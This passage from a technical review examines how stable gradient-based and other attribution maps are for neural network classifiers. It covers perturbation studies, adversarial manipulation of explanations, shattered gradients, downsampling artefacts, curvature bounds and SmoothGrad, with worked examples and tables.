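A difference of 1.16 corresponds to a cosine similarity of only 0.33. The values for digits are much lower, probably because most pixels are black and multiplying by the input nearly removes them from the map. Without this multiplication, the input gradient had a max-sensitivity of 0.86 on digits.

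SHAP was the most stable of these four methods on both datasets where Yeh and colleagues tested it, although Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had found it less stable than gradient-based methods. The two studies differ in how they measured stability, scaled the maps and chose the altered inputs, and any of these differences could have reversed the order.

Max-sensitivity does not require the model's output to stay the same when the image is altered. The model may have changed its prediction for some of the altered images, in which case their maps should have changed too. The figures therefore combine the instability of the attribution method and the instability of the model.

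Studies also change pixels by different amounts, which makes their results even harder to compare. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.1 is about 25 of the usual 256 brightness levels. Ghorbani and colleagues report results for changes of at most 8 levels. They used 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, a small convolutional network called SqueezeNet and three methods: the input gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT.

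When every pixel value was randomly raised or lowered by 8, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, on average, for all three methods. Chance alone would give about 2%. The overall shape of the maps changed little, however. Much of the loss came from local rearrangement, which matters to a reader studying individual pixels but not to one who wants to know which object the map marks.

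Changes they chose by search were far more effective. The predicted labels stayed the same and the network's confidence hardly changed, but the bright areas of the maps shifted to other parts of the picture. In one photograph of a trailer truck, the bright area moved to a cloud above the truck. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb. The maps were more stable on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. This fits the calculation above, because the smaller CIFAR-10 images have fewer input values whose changes can add up.

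Ghorbani and colleagues blame the network for these results. The input gradient correctly measures how the output responds to tiny changes at a given input, both before and after the image changes. If the two maps differ, the network responds differently at the two points. This is a good defence of the input gradient as a measurement, but it does not help a doctor who reads the map as a list of the regions that led to a diagnosis. The defence is also weaker for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, because they are supposed to explain the whole difference between the input and a baseline, and that difference has hardly changed.

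They also compared the direction in which the map changes fastest with the direction in which the prediction changes fastest, for 1,000 images from CIFAR-10. The two can be at right angles, so a network that resists attempts to change its predictions may still have unstable maps. (Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles as well, so the result mainly shows that the two directions need not be related.)

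In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed that a small change to an image can turn its map into one of the experimenter's choosing. In one example, an altered photograph of a dog received a map that closely matched the map for a photograph of a cat. They repeated this on VGG-16 with 100 images for each of six methods, including the input gradient, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001. They got similar results with three other convolutional networks and on CIFAR-10.

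The study controls for the model's output better than the others because it keeps all class probabilities nearly constant, not just the predicted label. This rules out the explanation that the network was about to change its prediction. The network may still have reached the same output by a different calculation, and for gradient maps the paper traces the instability to the curvature of the model. Its theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation or LRP, so the cause is still unknown for those methods.

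Dombrowski and colleagues kept the changes to the images small but set no fixed limit on their size. They then checked how similar the images were with several measures and by eye. The experiment therefore shows that nearly invisible changes are enough to alter an attribution map, but it doesn't give a rate comparable with the values of Yeh and colleagues.

Nie and colleagues found that the guided backpropagation map barely changed when they altered a panda photograph to get a different label, but Dombrowski and colleagues changed guided backpropagation maps completely by altering images specifically for that purpose. A method can be stable against one kind of change but not another, so a claim of stability means little unless researchers say which changes they tried.

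### Comparing the map with the model's behaviour

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether a network can give inputs the same label through different calculations. They trained a network with 100 hidden units to separate points from two classes arranged in circles, then added small amounts of noise to a point. The network predicted the same class for all the altered points, but the hidden activations of some were far from those of the original point and closer to those of the other class.

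They then tested six attribution methods and a control that assigned random scores, using 100 test records from each of three tabular datasets on credit risk, bail decisions and income. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad did best on the representation and output measures, as one might expect from a method that averages over noisy copies of the input.

Every method had a lower median for relative input stability than for the other two measures. The three measures divide by different quantities, and the changes in the input were larger numbers in this experiment, so the lower medians don't mean that the maps are more stable with respect to the input. The measures are useful only for comparing methods with each other.

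Agarwal and colleagues also proved that relative input stability can't exceed the representation measure multiplied by a constant that depends on how fast the hidden layer responds to the input. In their experiments, the bound was on average 233% higher than the actual value. That is too loose to predict how stable a particular map will be, although they describe the bound as tight.

Dividing by the change in the hidden layer is the most direct of these attempts to separate the model's instability from the method's. A high value means that the map changed a lot although the activations barely changed, which suggests that the method is the source of the instability. But the result depends on the choice of layer. Hidden units can also change without much effect on the output, and because these changes increase the denominator, an unstable map could still get a good score.

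### Ordinary changes to a photograph

Deliberately chosen disturbances matter mainly if someone wants to deceive the reader of a map, but changes in light and camera angle happen all the time. Tětková and Hansen (2023), in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, tested six such changes on a ResNet50 classifier. Changing the brightness, hue or saturation should leave the map unchanged. For rotation, shifting and scaling, they expected the map to transform with the image (equivariance), so they applied the same transformation to the original map before comparing it with the map of the transformed image.

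They changed each photograph by increasing amounts until the network's probability for the correct class had fallen by about 10%. At every step they recorded this probability and the correlation between the new map and the original one. They averaged each over the whole range and divided the average correlation by the average probability. A value below 1 means the map was less stable than the prediction. The table shows the averages for 391 photographs that the network classified correctly.

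| Method | Brightness | Hue | Saturation | Rotation | Scaling | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Gradient times input | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Deconvolution | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.01 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
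| LRP, positive contributions only | 0.92 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

The LRP variant in the table uses only positive contributions in the convolutional layers, much like the rule that gave continuous maps for the max function. Two other variants scored between 0.48 and 1.01. Tětková and Hansen found similar tendencies in two other convolutional networks, VGG-16 and EfficientNetV2. Training the network on altered photographs barely changed how stable its maps were.

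They conclude that explanations are usually less robust than classifications. The ranking of the methods is convincing, since the gaps are large and the statistical uncertainty is at most 0.007. The comparison with the classifier is less convincing, because it is between a correlation and a probability. A fall in correlation from 1 to 0.8 is not obviously as serious as a fall in probability of 0.2. The maps could also score higher on a measure that compared coarse regions instead of pixels.

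Measuring stability by pixel-by-pixel correlation may also explain why the noisiest maps did worst under rotation, scaling and shifting. Rotating or scaling an image means calculating new values between the old pixels. In a finely speckled map, neighbouring pixels have little in common, so even a slight misalignment destroys the correlation, while a map with broad bright areas would remain correlated.

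Dividing by the stability of the prediction accounts for some of the model's own instability, but only as far as the probability reflects it.

The most stable method was not the most faithful. Tětková and Hansen ran a deletion test that replaced up to 20% of the pixels with black, and guided backpropagation and deconvolution did poorly. They cite Nie and colleagues' finding that both methods partly reconstruct the image. A reconstruction rotates with the photograph and changes little when the lighting changes, so such a method should be highly stable whether or not it explains the prediction. The LRP variants did well on both the stability and deletion tests, so a method can be stable under ordinary changes and still reflect what the network uses.

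### Changes that stay close to real data

Random noise can produce inputs that could never occur. If a bank's records contain each applicant's age and years of employment, changing both at random might create a 25-year-old who has worked for 20 years. The model was not trained on anyone like this and may behave arbitrarily. If the map is unstable for such an input, the bank learns little about how reliable the explanations are for real applicants.

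In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) generate altered records that resemble the observed data. They rely on the manifold hypothesis, the idea that real data fill only a small, thin part of the space of possible inputs. Their measure of robustness lies between 0 and 1, so it can be compared across methods and datasets, unlike the local Lipschitz estimate, which has no upper limit. Their measure also doesn't require knowing the correct explanation or how the data were generated.

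Vascotto and colleagues applied the measure to neural networks trained on eight tabular datasets and to three attribution methods designed for such networks, including DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients. They left out LIME, SHAP, the input gradient and gradient times input because earlier studies had found them unstable, so the experiments can't show whether those four methods would look more stable under realistic changes. They also combined the rankings from several methods into one, which they argue helps people understand a decision and judge how robust its explanation is.

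Testing only inputs close to the data removes one cause of misleading results, but it doesn't show whether instability comes from the model or the attribution method. Two realistic loan applications can still lie on opposite sides of a real threshold in the model. Restricting the inputs also makes the test milder, because it excludes many of those that a search would find.

Text has a similar but more severe problem. A word can't change by a tiny amount the way a shade of grey can, so a test has to replace whole words or add noise to the numbers that represent them inside the model. A synonym can change the meaning of a sentence, and the noisy numbers may not correspond to any word. The image tests described here used convolutional networks, and the others used small datasets or tables. Their numerical results should not be applied to transformers, the type of network behind current language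 models, without new experiments.

### Different maps for the same input

The simplest way to hold the model's behaviour constant is to leave the input unchanged. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran each method 50 times on the same record and asked how much of the resulting ranking a reader could trust.

Their measure treats the scores of each feature as a distribution over the 50 runs. If $p$ and $q$ are the distributions of two features, the distance between them is

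$$d(p, q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p, q)}{\int \max(p, q)}$$

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For two bell curves of equal width, it is 0.55 if their averages are one standard deviation apart and 0.81 if they are two apart. Conti and colleagues call a map $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number for which the top $k$ features are all separated from one another by at least a chosen distance. A reader can then rely on the order of the first $k$ features but not on the order of the features below them.

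They compared LIME, SHAP, DiCE (a counterfactual method) and random scores on 50 records from each of four tabular datasets. On random forests, SHAP had a higher $k$ than LIME for every record in two of the datasets, and for 84% and 64% of the records in the other two. DiCE was hardly more reliable than chance in some cases. On the Churn dataset, it had a higher $k$ than the random scores for only 4% of the records.

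SHAP did so well on two of the datasets because it used enough samples to give nearly the same scores on every run. More samples would probably improve LIME too, so the comparison depends on the sample size, which Conti and colleagues kept the same for both methods.

A low $k$ can come from the model rather than the attribution method. If a model relies equally on two features, their scores should be about the same. No method can then rank them reliably, and the useful conclusion is that they are tied. Conti and colleagues confirmed the effect on $k$ with artificial data in which they knew each feature's true importance. As they put more features into the same range of importance, $k$ fell.

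The measure is also of little use for methods without a random component. The input gradient gives the same scores every time, so all features with different scores are perfectly separated and $k$ is at its maximum. Its maps can still change completely when the image changes slightly, which repeated runs on one image cannot detect.

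## Why are input gradients noisy and abrupt?

The input gradient involves no random sampling, so its noise and jumps must come from the network, and much of both comes from the ReLU units. For any input, some of these units are on and the rest are off. As long as none switches, the network computes a linear function with a constant gradient. The input space therefore divides into regions, each with its own gradient. The output stays continuous at the border between two regions because a unit's value is zero when it switches, but the gradient jumps because the unit's slope changes at once from zero to its full value.

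### A unit that hardly matters to the output

A network with two hidden units and four pixels shows how this can spoil both focus and stability:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_3 + x_4 - 0.99)$$

| Input | Output | Input gradient | Attribution entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.01 | (1, 1, −1, 1) | 1.39 |
| (1, 0.98, 1, 1) | 1.00 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |

At the first input, the second unit is barely on. It supplies 1% of the output but three of the four scores, so the map has the highest possible entropy. Darkening the second pixel by 0.02 switches the unit off and removes all three scores, so the map changes 87 times as much as the input.

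Input gradients are noisy and abrupt because they include every active unit at its full slope, however small its activation. A large network can have many barely active units. These add noise to the map, and a tiny change to the image can turn them off, abruptly removing their contributions.

### Shattered gradients

The number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth, so a deep network's gradient can jump at a very large number of borders between regions. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied this effect in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, using networks with random weights, one input and one output. They used 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2.

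In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient changed like a random walk as the input grew. Units switched on one at a time and each added its weight to the total, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, the gradients at neighbouring inputs looked like independent random numbers, an effect Balduzzi and colleagues call shattering.

Their theory treats the gradient as a sum over all paths through the network. A path contributes the product of its weights if every unit on it is active, and nothing otherwise. When the weights are random, different paths are uncorrelated, so two inputs have correlated gradients only to the extent that they share active paths. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half of the units in each layer are active for each input and a quarter are active for both. The inputs then share half of their active units in each layer, and over $L$ layers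 the correlation is

$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^L$$

which is about 0.001 for ten layers.

Skip connections slow this decay. A layer with a skip connection adds its result to a copy of its input, and the copied signal gets through whether or not any unit is active. If the copy and the layer's result count equally, the shared fraction is the average of 1 and 1/2, and the correlation becomes $(3/4)^L$, which is still only 0.056 for ten layers.

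The large improvement comes from adding batch normalisation, which rescales the activations to a standard mean and spread. In a network with skip connections, this rescaling reduces how much the later layers add relative to the copied signal. The correlation then falls roughly as $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$, where $L$ is the number of layers and $\beta$ scales what each layer adds. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.1 with $\beta = 1$ and 0.7 with $\beta = 0.1$.

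The assumption about shared units describes two unrelated inputs. Two nearly identical images share far more active units, so their gradients should stay correlated through more layers. By the same calculation, if two images share 99% of their active units in every layer, their gradients have a correlation of 0.61 after 50 layers without skip connections. If they share 90%, the correlation is 0.005. The direct evidence for nearby inputs comes from the experiment with one-number inputs.

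The theory all concerns untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce shattering. It therefore explains why gradients can be abrupt, but doesn't predict how abrupt they are in a trained classifier. Skip connections evidently don't eliminate the problem, since Tětková and Hansen found unstable gradient maps on ResNet50, which has skip connections, as well as on VGG-16, which doesn't.

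### Speckle and grids from downsampling

Shattering describes how the gradient changes from one input to the next. The fine texture within a single map comes partly from the layers that shrink the image in a convolutional network.

Max-pooling typically keeps the largest value in each 2 by 2 block. During backpropagation, the position of that value receives the whole gradient, and the other three receive zero. Average pooling would give each position a quarter of the gradient. Max-pooling also makes the gradient jump to a different position as soon as a different value becomes the largest.

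A strided convolution shrinks the image by moving its filter two pixels at a time, so different pixels meet different weights. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Deep Saliency*, give an example with a 16 by 16 image in which every pixel is 1, and the filter

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the output is the sum of all the filter's responses, one pixel in every block of four has a gradient of −1 and the other three have a gradient of 1. The map shows a regular grid even though the image is uniform. Larger filters overlap unevenly. When a 3 by 3 filter moves two pixels at a time, it covers some pixels once, some twice and some four times.

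*Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) describes an extreme case in ResNet34 and ResNet50. Both networks contain 1×1 convolutions with stride 2, which pass gradients back to only a quarter of their input positions, on a fixed grid.

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured how much of a gradient's variation is high-frequency, meaning it alternates over short distances. In ResNet50, this share jumped at each max-pooling layer between the network's main blocks. The pattern was similar before training, which suggests that it comes from the architecture rather than from training. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling clearly reduced the high frequencies, and VGG-16 gave similar results.

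This kind of noise can lower a map's attribution entropy. If a grid pattern leaves a score on only one pixel in four of an otherwise even map, the entropy falls by $\ln 4 = 1.39$. Lower entropy counts as sharper focus, although most readers would call the map noisier. Downsampling therefore damages spatial smoothness more reliably than it damages focus.

### How curvature limits the change in a map

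A smooth activation function replaces the jump with a gradual transition, and its curvature limits how fast the map can change. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) derive this limit for a single-layer model, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, where $H$ is smooth.

The gradient map of this model is $H'(w \cdot x)\, w$. If the input changes from $x$ to $x'$, only the factor in front of $w$ changes:

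$$\lVert M(x') - M(x) \rVert = \left| H'(w \cdot x') - H'(w \cdot x) \right| \lVert w \rVert$$

By the mean value theorem, the slope $H'$ changes by at most the largest value of $|H''|$ times the distance between $w \cdot x$ and $w \cdot x'$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that distance is at most $\lVert w \rVert \lVert x' - x \rVert$. Together these give

$$\lVert M(x') - M(x) \rVert \le \sup|H''|\; \lVert w \rVert^2\; \lVert x' - x \rVert$$

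The factor in front of $\lVert x' - x \rVert$ is an upper limit on the local Lipschitz constant. Softplus, a rounded version of the ReLU, shows how it behaves:

$$H(s) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln(1 + e^{\beta s})$$

Here $\beta$ sets the sharpness of the bend, and $|H''|$ is at most $\beta/4$. If $w$ has length 1, the map changes at most 0.25 times as much as the input when $\beta = 1$ and at most 25 times as much when $\beta = 100$. Doubling the weights quadruples both limits. As $\beta$ grows, softplus approaches the ReLU and the limit goes to infinity.

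In a single-layer model the scores can only grow, shrink or change sign together, so the bound doesn't cover the shifts of bright areas that Ghorbani and colleagues found in deep networks.

### Why averaging along a path helps only in part

Integrated Gradients replaces the slope at the input with the average slope along a line from a baseline, here called $u$. Bhusal and colleagues show that its map in the same model is

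$$M(x) = \big((x - u) \odot w\big)\, A(x), \qquad A(x) = \int_0^1 H'\big(w \cdot (u + \alpha(x - u))\big)\, d\alpha$$

where $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature. Moving the input changes both factors. The change in $x - u$ alters the map by at most $\sup|H'|\,\lVert w \rVert \lVert x' - x \rVert$. The average slope $A$ changes less than the slope at the input could, because a point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line moves only $\alpha$ times as far as the end, and the average of $\alpha$ is one half. The bound is therefore

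$$\lVert M(x') - M(x) \rVert \le \left( \sup|H'|\, \lVert w \rVert + \tfrac{1}{2} \sup|H''|\, \lVert w \rVert^2\, \lVert x - u \rVert \right) \lVert x' - x \rVert$$

In Integrated Gradients, averaging halves the curvature term, but the term is also multiplied by the distance to the baseline. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with every value at 0.5, the distance to a black baseline is 194, so the two effects together multiply the term by 97. The scores also grow with the distance, so this doesn't make Integrated Gradients 97 times less stable than the gradient. Relative to the size of the map, the curvature term is roughly half as large as the gradient's, and the slope term adds to it.

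With ReLU units the bound is infinite, and the benefit of averaging depends on where the borders lie. In the two-unit example, the line from a black baseline reaches the second unit's border after 99% of its length. The unit's slope counts for only 1% of the average, so the map is $(1, 0.01, -0.01, 0.01)$. Darkening the second pixel now changes the map by 0.87 times the change in the input.

In a ReLU network without bias terms, however, every border passes through the black baseline, so no unit switches on or off along the line from the baseline to the input. All the gradients in the average are therefore the same, and Integrated Gradients reduces to gradient times input, as it did for $\max(x_1, x_2)$.

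### Surfaces of constant output

Dombrowski and colleagues use geometry to explain how they could change an attribution map almost at will while keeping the output nearly constant. All the inputs with the same output form a surface, like a contour line, and the gradient is at right angles to it. Changing the map without changing the output requires moving the input along this surface. The gradient keeps its direction where the surface is flat, but can turn within a very short distance where the surface bends sharply.

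The inputs where the max function outputs 0.501 form an L-shaped line with its corner at $(0.501, 0.501)$. The points $(0.501, 0.499)$ and $(0.499, 0.501)$ lie on either side of the corner, so the gradient turns 90 degrees between them. Rounding the corner into an arc of radius 0.001 would make the map continuous, but the gradient would still turn 90 degrees over a distance of 0.0016.

Their theorem applies to softplus networks and to gradient maps scaled to length 1, in a neighbourhood where the gradient doesn't vanish:

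$$\lVert M(x) - M(x') \rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(x, x') \le \beta\, C\, d(x, x')$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest principal curvature, or how sharply the surface bends in its most curved direction. The constant $C$ depends on the network's weights, and $d$ is the length of the shortest route between the two inputs along the surface. If the surface folds back on itself, this route can be much longer than a straight line. Two images that look alike can then have very different maps even where the curvature is moderate.

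The theorem gives an upper bound, so high curvature allows a large change but doesn't make one likely. An attacker can search for the directions in which the surface bends sharply, whereas random noise is spread across all directions.

The theorem requires the output to stay exactly constant, but real attacks change it slightly. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) removed this restriction by using the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives. Along any path between two inputs, the gradient map changes by at most the largest norm of the Hessian times the length of the path.

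They also bound the Hessian of a fully connected network with $L$ layers. If every weight matrix has norm $W$, and the activation function's slope and curvature never exceed 1 and $\Sigma_2$, the bound is

$$\lVert \text{Hessian} \rVert \le \Sigma_2 \sum_{m=1}^{L} W^{L+m}$$

For ten layers of softplus with $\beta = 1$, this limit is 2.5 if $W = 1$ and about 520,000 if $W = 2$. The limit on the whole network's curvature can therefore be extremely high even when each unit curves gently. It assumes the worst case in every layer, so it is a poor guide to the curvature at any particular image.

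### Taking the switch out of the backward pass

Samek and colleagues trace the problem to the backward pass through each ReLU, which multiplies the signal by 1 if the unit is on and by 0 if it is off. This makes the backward pass discontinuous and, in their words, "strongly local". For an image of a car, they expect the gradient map to show mainly what would make the car look more or less like a car, and few of the features that make up the whole car.

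LRP has no such factor. It divides a unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, so a barely active unit passes on little relevance. In the two-unit example, the second unit receives a relevance of 0.01, and the $\epsilon$ rule with a negligible $\epsilon$ gives $(1, 0.01, -0.01, 0.01)$, the same map as Integrated Gradients.

This result depends on whether the rule counts the bias of −0.99 as a contribution. If it does, the unit's contributions add up to 0.01 instead of 1, and every share becomes 100 times larger. The map is then $(1, 1, -1, 1)$, as noisy as the gradient. Without bias terms, the $\epsilon$ rule has the same jumps as gradient times input, even though its formula contains no switch.

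Rules that separate positive from negative contributions are different, and one of them gave continuous maps for the max function. But in Samek and colleagues' version of LRP, max-pooling still sends the relevance back to the position that had the largest value, so the relevance switches to another position when that one becomes the largest. Dombrowski and colleagues also manipulated LRP maps computed with a rule based on positive weights, so removing the on-off factor was not enough to protect the maps.

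### Do transformers escape the problem?

Transformers typically use smooth activation functions such as GELU, which multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable is smaller than that input. GELU has no kink, so the gradient can't jump the way it does in a ReLU network. Its curvature reaches 0.80, about the same as softplus with $\beta = 3.2$. Large weights can still make the gradient change almost as abruptly as a jump, because the upper bound on how fast the attribution map can change grows with the square of the weights.

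Smoother activation functions make input gradients less noisy. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, trained networks that differed only in how much they rounded the ReLU's kink. More rounding gave gradient maps with less high-frequency variation on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a small set of photographs tested at two image sizes. The effect was gradual, so the degree of smoothness matters, and removing the kink guarantees little by itself.

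Transformers also contain attention, which mixes information from different parts of the input using weights that depend on the input. These weights change smoothly, but when the scores that determine them are large, a small change in the input can shift nearly all the weight from one part to another. The 2020 bound on the Hessian covers fully connected layers but not attention.

Muzellec and colleagues tested a vision transformer (ViT) alongside ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that, like ViT, uses the smooth activation GELU. They report consistent results for all three, so smooth activations did not remove the high frequencies. Filtering them out of the gradient improved the maps less for ViT than for the convolutional networks, and they suspect that the noise in transformer gradients has a different source. Bhusal and colleagues used only convolutional networks and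 warn that training for robustness may affect transformers differently. Language models may also behave differently from ViT, which was tested as an image classifier.

### An artefact or a true report?

Muzellec and colleagues regard the high frequencies as an artefact. For a small change $\delta$ to the image, the gradient predicts the new output as

$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + \delta \cdot \nabla f(x)$$

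Researchers removed more and more of the high frequencies from the gradient and found that its predictions of the output hardly got worse. Gradients made of zeros, shuffled values or random noise predicted the output less well. The researchers concluded that the high frequencies contain no useful information.

Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the noise reflects the network's reliance on high-frequency information. They support this with a theorem for data such as images, where neighbouring features have similar values. The theorem relates the finest variation in a gradient map to how sharply the network's output changes with the pixel values. In their experiment with rounded ReLUs, less abrupt networks had smoother maps, which is consistent with the theorem.

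But the output can respond sharply to a pixel without relying on it much. In the two-unit example, the output responds sharply to three pixels through a unit that contributes only 1% of its value.

Herdt and colleagues found a hint that even the grid pattern may be partly real. They replaced the strided convolutions in several classifiers with smoother downsampling trained to imitate the original layers. ResNet50's accuracy barely changed, from 76.15% to 76.05%. The maps became smoother, but the deletion score for DeepLIFT maps of hidden layers was on average 11.8% worse. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original networks may depend on fewer pixels, because strided convolution gives some pixels more influence than others. But the comparison is between two different networks, so it can't show that the grid in the original map was correct.

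Their example with the uniform image helps reconcile the two positions. The gradient is 1 at three of every four pixels and −1 at the fourth, and smoothing would make it 0.5 everywhere. If every pixel becomes brighter by 0.1, both versions correctly predict that the output rises by 12.8. If only the pixels with a gradient of −1 become brighter by 0.1, the output falls by 6.4. The original gradient predicts this correctly, but the smoothed one predicts a rise of 3.2.

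The grid therefore accurately shows how the model responds to changes with the same fine pattern, but it is irrelevant to changes that affect neighbouring pixels equally. The same would hold for an untrained network, so finding the pattern before training doesn't make it false. Muzellec and colleagues' result likewise depends on which changes they tried, because changes with little fine detail could not have revealed a loss of accuracy. The response to a pixel-wide grid is probably noise to a reader who wants to know whether the classifier used the dog or the book, but someone studying how an attacker could alter single pixels would need it.

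## Does averaging away the noise improve an explanation?

SmoothGrad is a popular way to clean up a gradient map without changing the model. It averages the maps of many noisy copies of an input. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values. They found that using more than about 50 copies hardly changed the resulting map.

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" argues for averaging from an experiment that changes a photograph in small steps into a copy people can't distinguish from the original. At each step, it measures the derivative of the class score with respect to a single pixel. The network classified every image correctly, but the derivative fluctuated sharply. The paper concludes that a local average should be more meaningful than the gradient at any one point.

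In a visual comparison on a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad gave more coherent maps than the input gradient or Integrated Gradients, especially for objects on a uniform background. This is good evidence that averaging makes maps look better, but it doesn't test whether they are more accurate.

### The gradient of a blurred model

With infinitely many copies, SmoothGrad computes the exact gradient of a different function. Define a blurred model whose output at $x$ is the original model's average output over noisy copies of $x$:

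$$f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x + \varepsilon)\right], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Differentiating an average gives the same result as averaging the derivatives, so

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla f(x + \varepsilon)\right]$$

The right-hand side is SmoothGrad's expected map. The identity requires signed gradients, so it fails for the version of SmoothGrad that averages absolute values. It also doesn't cover NoiseGrad, which adds noise to the model's weights, or FusionGrad, which combines SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) groups all three as methods that add noise to reduce noise.

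The blurred model's gradient can't jump. To see why, write it as a weighted average of the original gradients, where $\varphi_\sigma$ is the density of the noise:

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \int \nabla f(z)\, \varphi_\sigma(z - x)\, dz$$

Moving the input from $x$ to $x'$ changes only the weights. If the norm of the original gradient never exceeds $L$, then

$$\lVert \nabla f_\sigma(x) - \nabla f_\sigma(x') \rVert \le L \int \left| \varphi_\sigma(z - x) - \varphi_\sigma(z - x') \right| dz \le \frac{L\sqrt{2/\pi}}{\sigma}\, \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

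The integral measures how poorly two bell curves overlap. It is zero when they coincide and grows by at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$ per unit of distance between their centres. A ReLU network's gradient usually has no finite Lipschitz constant, so a limit of about $0.8L/\sigma$, which halves when the noise level $\sigma$ doubles, is an improvement.

The function $f(x) = |x|$ shows the cost. Its gradient is −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right.

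| Input | Output of $f$ | Output of $f_\sigma$ | Gradient of $f$ | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1\sigma$ | $0.1\sigma$ | $0.80\sigma$ | 1 | 0.08 |
| $\sigma$ | $\sigma$ | $1.17\sigma$ | 1 | 0.68 |
| $2\sigma$ | $2\sigma$ | $2.02\sigma$ | 1 | 0.95 |

At $x = 0.1\sigma$, a tiny increase in $x$ raises the output by the same amount, but the SmoothGrad score implies a rise only 8% as large. The score is correct for the blurred model, whose output at this point is eight times the original model's.

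Between $-0.1\sigma$ and $0.1\sigma$, the true gradient changes by 2 and the smoothed one by only 0.16, but both change sign. If we scale every map to length 1, smoothing makes no difference here, so the whole gain in stability comes from smaller scores.

With more features, the gain from averaging can be more than a change of scale. When the second pixel darkened by 0.02, the gradient map of the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_3 + x_4 - 0.99)$ changed 87 times as much as the input. With $\sigma = 0.15$, the second unit is on for 51.5% of the noisy copies before the pixel darkens and 48.5% after, so the SmoothGrad map goes from $(1, 0.515, -0.515, 0.515)$ to $(1, 0.485, -0.485, 0.485)$. It changes only 2.7 times as much as the input.

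Smoothing doesn't make this map more focused, though. The attribution entropy is 1.34 before the change and 1.33 after it, both close to the maximum of 1.39. After the change, the second unit is off and contributes nothing to the output, but the smoothed map still assigns its three pixels nearly half of the unit's slope, while the plain gradient assigns them zero.

### What fifty noisy copies can show

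The limit on the Lipschitz constant applies to the expected map, which a real SmoothGrad map only estimates. For the function $|x|$ at $x = 0.1\sigma$, each noisy copy has a gradient of either −1 or 1. The average of 50 copies has a standard deviation of 0.14, which is larger than the expected value of 0.08, and it has the wrong sign in roughly a quarter of runs.

Using the same 50 noise patterns for every input removes this variation between runs, but the average then jumps by 0.04 each time one of the noisy copies crosses zero. These jumps are much smaller than the original one, but they still rule out a finite Lipschitz constant.

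The noisy copies are also further from the original than the word "local" suggests. If the values of a 224 by 224 colour photograph run from 0 to 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.15, nearly every copy is a Euclidean distance of about 58 from the photograph. The distance from a uniformly mid-grey photograph to a black one is 194. SmoothGrad therefore averages the network's behaviour on visibly noisy pictures, which the network may treat differently from the clean one.

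Many of these noisy copies aren't valid images. For a black pixel, half of the noise values push the brightness below zero. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that such samples add their own noise to the map, and reports that the probability of sampling outside the valid range is as high as 12.62%. That probability doesn't measure how wrong the scores are.

### When a smoother map predicts the output better

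Smoothing can still make a map more faithful, depending on the test. Yeh and colleagues measure faithfulness with infidelity, which treats the map as a linear prediction of how much the output falls when we subtract $I$ from the input:

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(I^T M(x) - \big(f(x) - f(x - I)\big)\right)^2\right]$$

A lower value is better. Which map is best depends on the distribution of $I$, which the researcher chooses. Yeh and colleagues prove that if $I$ is a tiny change to one feature, the best map approaches the input gradient. If $I$ sets one feature at a time to zero, the best map, multiplied by the input, gives the occlusion scores.

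If $I$ is Gaussian noise with the same $\sigma$ as SmoothGrad, integration by parts shows that the best map is exactly SmoothGrad's expected map. The input gradient and SmoothGrad are therefore both optimal, but for changes of different sizes.

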